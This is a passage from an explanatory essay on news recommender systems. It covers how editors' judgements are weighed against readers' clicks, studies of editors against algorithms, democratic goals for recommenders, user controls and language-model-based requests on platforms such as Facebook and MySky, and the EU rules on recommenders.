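Readers also need a better alternative to switch to. In the Meta case, people shifted substantial time between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. This gives Meta a strong reason not to overload its feeds with advertisements. Switching is less help to someone who is tired of engagement ranking, since TikTok also chooses videos by analysing what users do. If every rival ranks in much the same way, switching won't get people a different kind of feed. Readers in a town with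 one newspaper have even less choice, because if they leave, they may lose all coverage of the council.

Companies can also fail to notice that their decisions are driving readers away. Suppose a site adds teasing links that raise its income per reader by 5 per cent but drive away an extra 1 per cent of its remaining readers each month. A two-week test will show a clear gain. After five months, the loss of readers will have cancelled out that gain, and after a year the site will be earning about 7 per cent less than it would have without the links. By then its staff may have made dozens of other changes and be unable to tell which one caused the loss.

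Facebook's experiment lasted long enough to avoid this problem. The typical participant had joined more than 11 years earlier. Among those surveyed, people with advertisements had on average been on Facebook slightly longer than people without them, so there was no sign that advertisements had driven users away. The experiment didn't vary the ranking of posts, so it can't show whether people would have left because of it.

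Habit can keep dissatisfied readers using a news site for years. Friedman describes people who tell researchers that they care about current events and wish they knew more about Gaza, but end up doing quizzes because that is what they are shown. They stay partly because they don't know where to look for something better. Others put up with a poor ranking because they value one thing on the site, such as the football results or a columnist. The company will count all of them as loyal users, but a daily visit from someone with no other source of council news is weak evidence that the person likes how the site arranges its news.

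## When do editors' judgements override readers' choices?

Editors override readers' choices, as measured by clicks, when they rank a story higher or lower than its expected clicks would. A newspaper does this when it leads with a council investigation even though more people would open the celebrity story below it. Readers may still approve, because people can want a newspaper to raise subjects they would never have clicked on.

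### How do editors' judgements enter the ranking?

Journalists can enter a news value for each story, as they do at Aftenposten. Editors can also pin a story, which fixes its position whatever the program predicts. At The Globe and Mail in Canada, for example, a program arranges almost the whole homepage, but editors always choose the top three stories, the Australian journalist Laura Gartry reports in *Personalised news*. Sky News in the United Kingdom doesn't personalise its homepage at all.

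Other methods limit what the program may recommend. Editors can exclude a subject, for instance by keeping reports of suicides out of personalised lists. They can also limit how long a story stays eligible. The Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad (FD) has one list for stories from the past 24 hours and another for stories between one and seven days old. A diversity target applies to the whole list. At the Danish company MedieHuset, for example, one proposal was that half of the recommended articles should be local.

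Some of these methods override readers much more than others. When news value is only one term in a score, a celebrity story with enough predicted clicks can still come first, but nothing can displace a pinned story. Editors who pin stories in the top three places on a page of thirty fill only a tenth of the page, but those places might attract 40 per cent of the clicks. A time limit often removes little that readers would have chosen, since most people lose interest in old news, but excluding a subject can remove much of what a few readers want.

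### Swedish Radio's "public service algorithm"

Sweden's public radio broadcaster, Sveriges Radio, built several of its values into its ranking software. According to Gartry, the criteria include whether reporters recorded a story on location, whether it features the voices of people affected, and whether it offers a new perspective or an independent viewpoint. A report with interviews from a flooded town could rank above a studio summary of the same flood, even if both would attract the same number of listeners.

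The broadcaster's newsrooms have received the program well, and others in the industry see it as a model. But some of the broadcaster's digital staff told Gartry it was a "straitjacket" that limits their freedom to arrange stories by hand. Some editors pin top stories or change a story's publication time to make it more visible.

These workarounds show that "editorial judgement" can mean either the general rules that the organisation agreed in advance, which the program applies, or an on-duty editor's decision about a particular story on a particular day. An editor who changes a publication time is overriding colleagues' rules as well as listeners' habits. The change also records a false time, which could mislead anyone who later studies how quickly listeners lose interest in old stories. The newsrooms' approval and the staff's complaints can't show whether listeners prefer the result.

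### Does an editorial value cost clicks?

In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) tested an editorial value on readers of the newspaper FD. Discussions among FD's developers, data scientists and journalists had identified two values that seemed important and feasible, which were freshness and the ability to surprise readers. The researchers tested only freshness, which was easier to program and less likely to make recommendations worse.

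FD's existing program predicted how well each article suited a reader, based on past clicks. The new version gave equal weight to recency:

score = 0.5 × predicted fit + 0.5 × recency

recency = 1 − 1/(1 + log(1 + h))

Here h is the number of hours from the start of the test to the article's publication, so later articles score higher. In late 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 1,108 long-standing readers to the old or the new ranking.

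The new ranking brought in more fresh articles with each update, as intended. Accuracy, measured by nDCG, fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in one list and from 0.498 to 0.474 in another, but rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in a third. None of these differences was statistically significant. Lu and colleagues conclude that a newspaper can add an editorial value without making its recommendations less accurate.

This was a weaker test than the equal weights suggest, because the formula gave newer articles only a small advantage. With natural logarithms, an article published 48 hours into the test scored 0.016 points more than one published at 24 hours. By the second week, the same one-day difference added only about 0.002 points, too little to change many rankings. Most readers also value freshness. A newspaper that promoted foreign news to people who rarely open it might well lose clicks, and this experiment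 can't show how many.

### Can editors predict clicks better than a program?

Editors may also choose the same articles as readers would, and even predict readers' choices better than a program does. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran a field experiment on a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. For over 20 weeks from December 2017, the site randomly varied between visits whether an editor or a program chose the fourth article on the homepage. The program picked the article that the visitor seemed most likely to click, out of about 80 that editors had already selected for the homepage.

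Across all visits, the program's choices got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks than the editors'. But when the researchers compared visits by the same person, the program's choices got about 4 per cent more. This comparison excludes people who came only once, and the program did worst with visitors it knew little about.

| Situation | Whose choice got more clicks |
|---|---|
| Visitor had come up to 3 times before | Editor's |
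| Visitor had come about 5 times before | Program's, by a small margin |
| Visitor had come about 50 times before | Program's, by 18.5 per cent |
| Day with surprising news | Editor's |
| Week when a bug stopped updates to personal data | Editor's |

In the published version of the paper, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) add that editors did relatively better when preferences varied more. They calculate that the best combination of editors and program could increase clicks by up to 13 per cent. A site could let editors choose for new visitors and on major news days, and let the program choose for regular visitors at other times.

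These editors weren't trying to override clicks. The site had no paywall, earned most of its money from advertising, and tended to feature the kinds of article that drew clicks on its homepage. The experiment therefore compares two ways of predicting what people will open, and provides little evidence about editors who promote a story because they think it important. It also covers only one position on the page, which received about 3 per cent of the site's clicks. The program also narrowed the range of subjects that individual visitors read, an effect that the click figures don't show.

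### How far apart are editors and readers?

*The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers*, published in Communications of the ACM, summarises research by Pablo Boczkowski, a media scholar at Northwestern University, and his colleagues on how much journalists' and readers' choices differ. They compared the ten most prominent stories on a homepage with the ten that readers opened most, and counted the public affairs stories in each list, meaning those about politics, economics, business and international affairs.

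On four American sites, the share of public affairs stories was 13 to 17 percentage points higher in the journalists' lists than in the readers' lists. On 11 newspaper sites in Western Europe and Latin America, the average gap was 19 points, or about two stories in ten. The gap ranged from 9 points at Clarín in Argentina to 30 at The Guardian, and was nearly the same on conservative sites as on centrist and liberal ones.

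To allow for the extra clicks that prominent stories get, Boczkowski and a colleague removed the stories that appeared on both American lists, and the gap widened by an average of 19 points. But removing shared stories was bound to widen the gap somewhat, even with nobody's choices changing. Suppose that six of the journalists' ten stories and four of the readers' ten are about public affairs, a gap of 20 points, and that the lists share four stories, two of them about public affairs. Without those four, public affairs makes up four of the journalists' six stories and two of the readers' six, a gap of 33 points.

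Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein extended the research to more than 50,000 stories on 20 sites in seven countries for their book *The News Gap* (2013). According to Ottovordemgentschenfelde's review in *Book Review* (2014), the gap between journalists' and readers' choices narrowed considerably during the American presidential election of 2008 and a political crisis in Argentina the same year. Readers' choices varied more than journalists' did.

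Later research has mostly confirmed the gap. *When digital audiences disregard the journalistic agenda* (Diez-Gracia and Sánchez-García, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published between 2010 and 2022 and concluded that the gap exists on many platforms and tends to shrink during crises. The war in Ukraine seems to be an exception. *Agenda and demand for information on the Ukrainian war* (Diez-Gracia, 2024) examined four leading newspapers over four weeks of 2022 and found that the war accounted for only 3 to 10 per cent of what readers opened or shared most. Three of the newspapers gave it less than a quarter of their front pages. Perhaps foreign crises hold readers' attention less well than domestic elections do.

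A gap between these lists can appear even when readers mostly choose public affairs. Suppose a site has 30 public-affairs stories and two celebrity stories, and each of 100 readers opens three public-affairs stories and one celebrity story. If they spread their choices evenly, each public-affairs story gets 10 clicks and each celebrity story gets 50. The celebrity stories top the most-read list, even though three quarters of the clicks went to public affairs. The categories are also crude. They count a storm warning as weather, which they group with sport and entertainment.

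### What should a recommender do for democracy?

Whether a gap of two stories in ten matters depends on what news is for. The legal scholar Natali Helberger argues in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that different theories of democracy call for different recommenders. On a liberal theory, which emphasises individual freedom, a recommender can do its job by helping people find what interests them. On a participatory theory, citizens need to know about matters they will have to decide together, so a recommender should show them news about these matters even if they wouldn't look for it. On a deliberative theory, people also need to see opposing arguments, presented calmly enough to consider.

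In *Recommenders with a Mission* (2021), Sanne Vrijenhoek, Helberger and colleagues added a critical theory, which favours people whom mainstream coverage neglects, and turned these ideas into five measures. Calibration measures how closely recommendations match a reader's own tastes, and fragmentation measures how much recommendations differ between readers. The other three measure how emotional the articles are, which viewpoints they represent, and how often people from minority groups appear.

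Whether a high diversity score is good depends on the theory of democracy behind it. A liberal theory accepts high fragmentation, but participatory and deliberative theories require it to be low. Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *It's just a robot that looks at numbers* that anyone who chooses a diversity objective is therefore building a journalistic aim into the program, whether or not they say so.

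In *RADio* (2022), Vrijenhoek and another group of colleagues calculate fragmentation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two readers, it runs from 0 if they get the same list to 1 if their lists have nothing in common:

fragmentation = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each story, p is its share of the first reader's list, q is its share of the second reader's list, and m is the average of p and q. Stories higher up a list have larger shares. For example, first place can have a weight of 1 and second place a weight of ½, which gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3 in a list of two.

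Suppose both readers get the council investigation first, then one gets a storm warning and the other a football report. For the investigation, p, q and m are all 2/3, so the logarithms are zero and it adds nothing. For the storm warning, p is 1/3 and m is 1/6, so it adds ½ × 1/3 × log₂(2), or 1/6. The football report adds the same amount, so fragmentation is 1/3. If the investigation came second on both lists, fragmentation would be 2/3, so moving the shared story to the top halves the score.

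A celebrity quarrel at the top of both lists would reduce fragmentation just as much, so a low score doesn't show that people share any useful knowledge. The measure is also based on exposure, so it counts a shared story even if readers don't open it.

In a separate study of 115 FD readers, Lu and colleagues found that the editors' front-page selection covered 30 per cent of the day's articles. Each reader's top five recommendations covered only 12 per cent, but all readers' recommendations together covered 77 per cent. Personalisation gave more of the newspaper's articles a chance to be read, but each reader saw fewer of them and had less in common with other readers. A newspaper that reduces this fragmentation gives up some of the wider coverage.

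### Is it paternalism to override clicks?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein (2013) can be accused of it in *A Junk News Diet*, where they compare public affairs news to vegetables, and news about sport, weather, entertainment and crime to dessert. They fear that readers' choices threaten the public service mission of news organisations. The blogger deepweave, in *The News Gap*, calls this the "make-them-eat-their-vegetables version" and argues that the same findings could help news organisations engage better with their readers.

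The case for letting editors override readers' choices is weaker if readers would rather they didn't. Lu and colleagues cite research in which audiences thought algorithms were a better way to get news than editors, though the strength of this belief varied between groups. Editors may also dismiss subjects that matter to people, such as crime in their street. Readers may lack interest in council news because they have seen little of it (an adaptive preference), but an editor can't assume so without testing it.

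Defenders of editors reply that people choose a newspaper partly for its judgement. Someone who orders a restaurant's set menu has let the chef choose each dish, so the chef doesn't override their choice by serving fish. Subscribing to a newspaper also reveals a preference, which can conflict with what the same person clicks on. This defence works best when readers know how the newspaper selects its stories and could easily switch to another. It is weak in a town with a single newspaper, or when an editor pursues a goal readers never agreed to, such as promoting the owner's business.

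Another defence is that citizens need some news in common. A voter who knows nothing about the council's plans may help elect people whose decisions affect everyone. An editor who shows that voter the plans for the neighbours' sake isn't being paternalistic, but still has to justify using one person's page to benefit others. A few shared places on the homepage, like the three at The Globe and Mail, may be reasonable, but the need for common news doesn't justify standardising the whole page.

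Readers' interests may also conflict less with editors' choices than most-read lists suggest. The Reuters Institute's *How relevance works for news audiences* reports that people express substantial civic interest, although some avoid traditional political news. If so, an editor who promotes a clear report on school budgets may be serving an interest readers already have.

### How could we tell whether readers agree?

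A low click rate on a pinned story can't show that readers object to it, since someone may be glad to have seen the headline without clicking. Subscriptions, as in the paywall study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, are better evidence, though a person can pay for an investigation without wanting it placed above the football results.

A newspaper could test directly whether readers approve of editors overriding their choices. It could give each reader a month with three stories on the page chosen by editors and a month with a fully personalised page, in random order, and explain the difference. Readers would then choose which version to keep, with no default. If most kept the editors' stories despite clicking on them less, that would be strong evidence that they approve.

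The question should be about the reader's own page, because people often recommend serious news for others. It would also help to give some readers three pinned stories chosen at random. If they liked these as much as the editors' picks, they would be endorsing variety, and the editors' judgement would have added nothing.

People reported slightly worse experiences with the Add News feed that Stray and colleagues tested, which is discouraging for editors. However, these people hadn't chosen the feed's outlets, so the argument that readers delegate the choice of stories to a newspaper doesn't apply to them. If most readers in the proposed test rejected the places reserved for editors' picks, a newspaper could still defend keeping a few to give readers some news in common, but it could no longer say that readers had asked for them.

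### Do rankings change what editors publish?

Editors' judgements depend partly on ranking programs, especially when much of a newspaper's audience comes through a platform. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared print and online headlines for the same articles in 11 American newspapers. Shen scored each headline's political slant by whether it used phrases more typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. On average, online headlines were more negative than print ones and leaned further left, though The Wall Street Journal's online headlines leaned further right.

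On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced a change to reduce political content in its feed. Shen examined 3,202 newspaper posts from the three weeks before and after. Each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with an extra difference of 0.71 points between the print and online versions before the announcement, and 0.41 points afterwards. Neither the headlines' emotional tone nor the number of posts changed in the same way. Views fell by about 27 per cent but engagement per view stayed much the same, so newspapers probably weren't responding to a sudden change in readers' tastes.

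The result is good evidence that newspapers adjusted their headlines to Facebook's ranking, but less clear evidence that the headlines became more neutral. In another of Shen's calculations, online headlines came to follow the slant of print headlines more closely, even when the print headline was partisan. The measure of slant can also be misleading. A New York Times online headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" counted as left-leaning, while the print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act", counted as neutral, although many readers would find "dismantling" the more loaded word.

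Shen also built a model of how users, Facebook and newspapers respond to one another. In the simulation, removing the extra weight the algorithm gave to slant eliminated about 90 per cent of the added slant that changes to the algorithm could remove, while removing the weight on engagement eliminated only 16 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions, including that Facebook alone decides which posts people view, so the comparison of headlines before and after the announcement is firmer evidence.

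Capozza and colleagues describe how reader data affect what journalists produce. A print publisher knew how many copies it sold but not which article had sold them, while an online publisher can see the clicks and advertising income from each article, so it has less reason to use profits from entertainment to pay for investigations. In one study they review, stories that drew more clicks at first were more likely to get follow-up coverage. In another, stories that got more attention on social media also got more coverage in mainstream news, even after the researchers controlled for the stories' newsworthiness.

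Experiments give clearer evidence that the incentive to attract attention changes what journalists write. When a Kenyan news outlet paid its writers by the click, they did less local reporting and wrote more attention-grabbing political stories. When German journalists could earn money by attracting attention, they wrote more negative and emotional headlines, and people who read such headlines learned less. In Russia, a day in the top five places on the aggregator Yandex News brought an outlet almost 380,000 extra visitors. After a law made the aggregator less likely to feature independent outlets, those outlets published longer articles and titles, which were less suited to its algorithm.

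The evidence is mixed. When broadband reached more of Norway and newspapers' income fell, local papers reduced their share of tabloid content and published more serious news that readers were less likely to find elsewhere. *On Metrics-Driven Homepages* (Zamith, 2016) followed 14 news organisations' homepages for two months and found that a story's popularity had only a limited effect on its later placement. Editors can therefore limit the influence of clicks on their own homepage, even if they write headlines with another company's ranking in mind.

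Journalists describe stepping in when an important story attracts few readers. Alaqabawy and colleagues interviewed nine journalists in Colorado and Texas. One said that when a well-reported story did badly online, the newsroom would experiment with the headline or send alerts at different times. Like the Swedish editors who change publication times, this newsroom was trying to override a program with its own judgement. Participants noted that rewriting a headline to attract clicks may compromise the work.

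Experiments that change only what readers see will miss such effects. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If so, switching to a chronological feed can't remove the influence of engagement ranking, because it will still contain headlines that newspapers wrote to do well in the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter may therefore have underestimated how much engagement ranking had changed the posts people saw.

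## Can readers instruct a recommender, and does it obey?

A reader who is tired of disaster videos can stop opening them and wait for the feed to change, or tell the recommender to show fewer. Social platforms offer many ways to make such a request, and Facebook and Threads now accept requests in ordinary sentences. How much a request changes the feed depends on how much weight the recommender gives it and for how long.

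### Ways to state a preference

The most familiar instruction is to follow an account or a topic. A ranked feed may still leave out most of what the account posts, as X's algorithm did with news organisations that people followed. Many services also ask new users to pick topics, and attach a "Not interested" button to each item. The button is quick to use but ambiguous. Someone who presses it on a report about the football club FCK may be rejecting football, the club, or a result they already know.

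Meta expanded Facebook's controls on 13 October 2026, as Hutchinson reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). A tool called "Your Algorithm" lists the interests Facebook has inferred from a user's activity. Users can remove interests, add others, or type what they want into a chatbot. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta promises that "your recommendations will update in real time".

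Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already uses, according to Trattner's *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026). A request for council news is therefore weighed alongside a long history of clicks on celebrities. Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) reports that when a user adds an interest, Meta gives it extra weight for a limited period. Facebook's earlier "Show more" and "Show less" buttons also changed ranking scores only temporarily, according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*.

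On Threads, another Meta app, people can make a request to the algorithm in a public post. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. The request lasts three days, which suits someone following a football tournament but is little use to someone who never wants to see celebrity gossip again.

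Bluesky lets people choose a different ranking program, and outside developers have built thousands of them. One is MySky, which Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University presented in September 2026. Users can see and adjust every stage of its ranking in a settings panel, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) gives an example in which the sliders are set to draw 30 per cent of candidate posts from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts those accounts liked, 25 per cent from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25 per cent from popular posts.

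MySky then scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is, and weights the two scores equally unless the user changes the balance. The constructiveness score rewards reasoning, curiosity and respect, and penalises scapegoating and toxicity (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). If a user lowers its weight, the feed becomes closer to an ordinary one ranked by engagement.

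Stray (2026) writes in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that more than 60,000 people were using MySky each day by late August. That figure counts everyone who opens the feed, including anyone who has never moved a slider and so gets the balance its makers chose. DiResta and Stray acknowledge that no algorithm is free of values, so they let users see and change the values in theirs.

### How does a written wish become a ranking?

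A large language model can use a reader's written request to rank posts in at least two ways. It can translate the request into settings that the recommender already has, for example by adding "local politics" to a list of interests. It can also read each candidate post alongside the request and rate how well the two match. MySky's developers plan to use the second method and include the rating as another term in the score.

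Suppose a reader of the invented news site writes "more about my town, less celebrity gossip". A language model rates how well each story fits the request, from 0 to 1. To put clicks on the same scale, the program divides each story's chance of being opened by the highest chance on the page. It then combines the two numbers:

score = (1 − w) × relative chance of opening + w × fit with the request

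| Story | Relative chance of opening | Fit with the request | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: council investigation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B: celebrity quarrel | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| C: storm warning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a weight of 0.2, the order is B, C, A, the same as if the reader had written nothing. The celebrity story stays first until the weight reaches about 0.43, and at 0.5 the order is A, C, B. A reader who saw no change might blame the language model for misunderstanding the request, although its ratings were sensible and only the weight was too low.

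The language model can also misunderstand a request. Tech and Social Cohesion imagines a reader asking, "keep the politics, but show me less outrage". The model would have to decide whether a calm report of a furious council meeting counts as outrage. Trattner notes that a reader may want to keep a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, which means separating the source from the subject and style of coverage. He argues that the service should explain how it interpreted a request, so that the reader can correct it.

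Even a program that interprets a reader's request perfectly can only reorder the posts that earlier stages have gathered. If none of those posts is about the council, no wording will bring council news to the top. Rating posts separately for each user also takes a lot of computation. If each of MySky's 60,000 daily users wrote a request and the program rated 500 posts for each of them once a day, it would need to make 30 million ratings a day.

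At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, staff from the large platforms thought that a language-model assistant might suit people whose wishes don't fit a menu. But they said that few users press even a single button, and that writing a sentence takes more effort.

### How many people use the controls?

Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few per cent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation up to tenfold, so the low use is partly due to design.

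Defaults have a large effect too. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about a control that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on themselves, 0.72 per cent did, compared with 35 per cent who left it on when Meta turned it on for them. This control doesn't affect ranking, but the gap shows that we can conclude little about people's wishes from settings they have never opened.

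Some people don't know the controls exist. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44 per cent didn't know YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of those who did know, 83 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations.

Other users doubt that feedback buttons do anything. In interviews for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), 12 of 15 people were dissatisfied because they couldn't tell whether the platform had processed their feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), another interview study, found that "Not interested" was the most common form of deliberate feedback. Twenty-one participants reported using it, and three had chosen interests from a list. Some complained that platforms responded slowly or not at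 all.

Readers seem to like the idea of control. In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam and colleagues showed 21 Dutch news readers a prototype with several kinds of control. The readers valued a profile they could understand and adjust, and ways to steer the algorithm toward their own goals, though some doubted that the controls would work as promised. People often welcome a feature in a discussion and then ignore it at home, so the study is better evidence about which controls to build than about how many readers would use them.

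Controls that few people use can still affect everyone's feed. At Facebook, people gave negative feedback only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive feedback. The company trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the X in the corner of a post. When it used the predictions in ranking, the survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also say that some users abuse these controls by blocking or reporting posts to make them less visible to other people.

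### Does the feed change when someone objects?

Liu and colleagues tested YouTube's buttons with programs that log in and behave like viewers. Each program first watched 40 videos on an assigned topic, such as the American political right, for up to 30 minutes each. This filled part of its homepage with similar videos. It then tried to clear these recommendations by repeating one strategy, such as disliking videos, deleting videos from its history or clicking "Not interested".

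"Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the recommendations on the topic from YouTube's homepage. None of the strategies significantly reduced recommendations on the pages where people watch videos, although watching the topic had not had much effect on those recommendations either.

Real users who had tried the button were less impressed, rating its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2022 study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in which volunteers installed an extension that pressed YouTube's buttons for them. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective at preventing similar recommendations, but participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective unless they kept using them.

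The results probably differ partly because the simulated users were perfectly consistent. After clicking "Not interested", they never watched another video on the topic, whereas a person might reject political videos in the morning and watch two that evening. Their results show that the button can work when later behaviour doesn't contradict it. The volunteers' results also reflect how YouTube responds when it does. YouTube has probably also changed since the audit, whose data date from August 2022.

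### Asking a few people and predicting for the rest

A platform can also learn stated preferences by surveying a small random sample of users and predicting everyone else's answers. This reaches people who would never have found a button or used it to complain, though many of them will ignore the survey.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank short videos. Each day, Facebook asks some users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Meta adjusts for differences between the people who answer and those who don't, and converts each answer into a yes or a no. A small model learns to predict that yes or no from the main system's forecasts of engagement, along with data on the user and the video. The system gives videos with high predicted scores a modest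 boost and moves those with low scores down.

These predictions are often wrong. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If half of all answers were yes and the model predicted yes half the time, it would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Meta reports better results with a new model. Users said that 48 per cent of the videos its previous rules had identified as matching their interests did match them, compared with 63 per cent for the new model.

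Small improvements for each video can add up over a whole feed. When Meta tested the model on more than ten million users, it found 5.4 per cent more high ratings, 6.8 per cent fewer low ones and 5.2 per cent more engagement, and people were more likely to keep returning. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers helps to retain users. Meta's test and *Retentive Relevance* (2025) both provide some. *Retentive Relevance* reports that in large experiments on a social platform, a survey-based score increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content.

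These results are stronger evidence for using surveys than the Twitter audit's simulated timeline, because people actually used the new feeds. They also weaken the argument that a company must lose engagement if it respects what users say. However, both experiments still include engagement in the score, and Meta's question about interests may not capture what readers want from news. Someone can truthfully answer that a story about a celebrity quarrel matches their interests and still wish they saw fewer stories like it.

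A company also influences users' answers by choosing the questions. Platforms have experimented with wording to find questions that agree with their existing measures of quality, and only some questions predict retention. A company that keeps only those is still selecting for retention, even though every answer came from a user. Outsiders could check for this only if the company published the questions it tried and rejected.

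### What should win when an instruction and later behaviour conflict?

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. Suppose the reader asks the recommender to stop, then a month later opens one article about a new treatment. The recommender could treat that click as renewed interest or keep following the instruction.

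There is a good case for following a reader's instruction over their clicks, because the instruction is deliberate and its meaning is clearer. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that in one public dataset of video viewing, users had explicitly marked some videos as unwanted despite high watch times. If watching always overrode a request to see less of a subject, the request would be useless to people who make it because they find the subject hard to resist.

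There is also a case for considering readers' behaviour alongside their instructions. People forget their settings, and someone who banned football after a bad season may be following it again two years later. Instructions can be hasty, and readers don't always know what they will enjoy. If a recommender never learned from later clicks, many people would be left with a feed that no longer suited them. But this argument is strongest for old or vague requests, and hardly applies to one the reader made last week.

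Companies may prefer to combine readers' instructions with their behavior, as Meta does, but an instruction can then gradually lose its effect. In an invented example, a recommender estimates a reader's interest in disaster stories as the share they open. The reader has opened 30 of the 100 they saw, so the estimate is 0.30. They then ask for fewer, and the recommender counts the request as 200 skipped stories, which lowers the estimate to 30/300, or 0.10. During a week of floods, they open 25 of the next 50 disaster stories. The estimate rises to 55/350, or about 0.16, and the recommender begins to show more of them. The reader never withdrew the request and has no way of knowing that it now has less effect.

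Trattner proposes that some requests should bind a recommender more strictly than others. If someone pauses a subject for a month or removes it, the instruction should hold for the stated time unless they change it. The recommender can adjust how it applies a "show less" request based on later behaviour, provided the service explains that it will. This is sensible because it lets readers choose how strictly the program must follow their instructions. They can also still look for a subject themselves, so a person who has paused recommendations of disaster videos could find a newspaper's flood coverage through search.

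Firm exclusions can hide stories that readers would want to see when the program misjudges what belongs to a subject. A reader who excludes "disasters" might never see a warning about a storm heading for their street. A newspaper could handle this by having editors pin urgent local warnings for everyone, and telling readers so when they set the exclusion. In less urgent cases, it could ask readers who have opened four articles on an excluded subject whether they want it back, since four more clicks would not settle that.

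### What does the law require?

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms, which distribute material from their users to the public. It generally doesn't cover a newspaper's recommender that chooses among the paper's own articles. Trattner summarises the two main provisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must give users a directly accessible setting to switch between them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

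Neither article requires a platform to obey an instruction like "fewer disaster videos", or to keep obeying it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and keep it. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had sued because the apps switched people back to a profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

Twitter gives a rough idea of how many people might take such an option. Research in 2022, before these rules applied, estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of its users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Companies have little reason to encourage more people to opt out, because in the 2020 election experiment, chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues add that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose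 by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, because the usual rankings also take quality into account. Readers who want less profiling may therefore have to accept more unreliable news, and Article 38 does nothing to prevent this.

European guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors go further and recommend letting users reset their feeds completely and permanently, and giving their feedback lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the European Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to children. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation. Trattner wants auditors to check over time whether an excluded subject returns early and whether "show less" makes a subject appear less often than in a suitable baseline. Such an audit would need simulated readers who sometimes click on what they have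 asked not to see.
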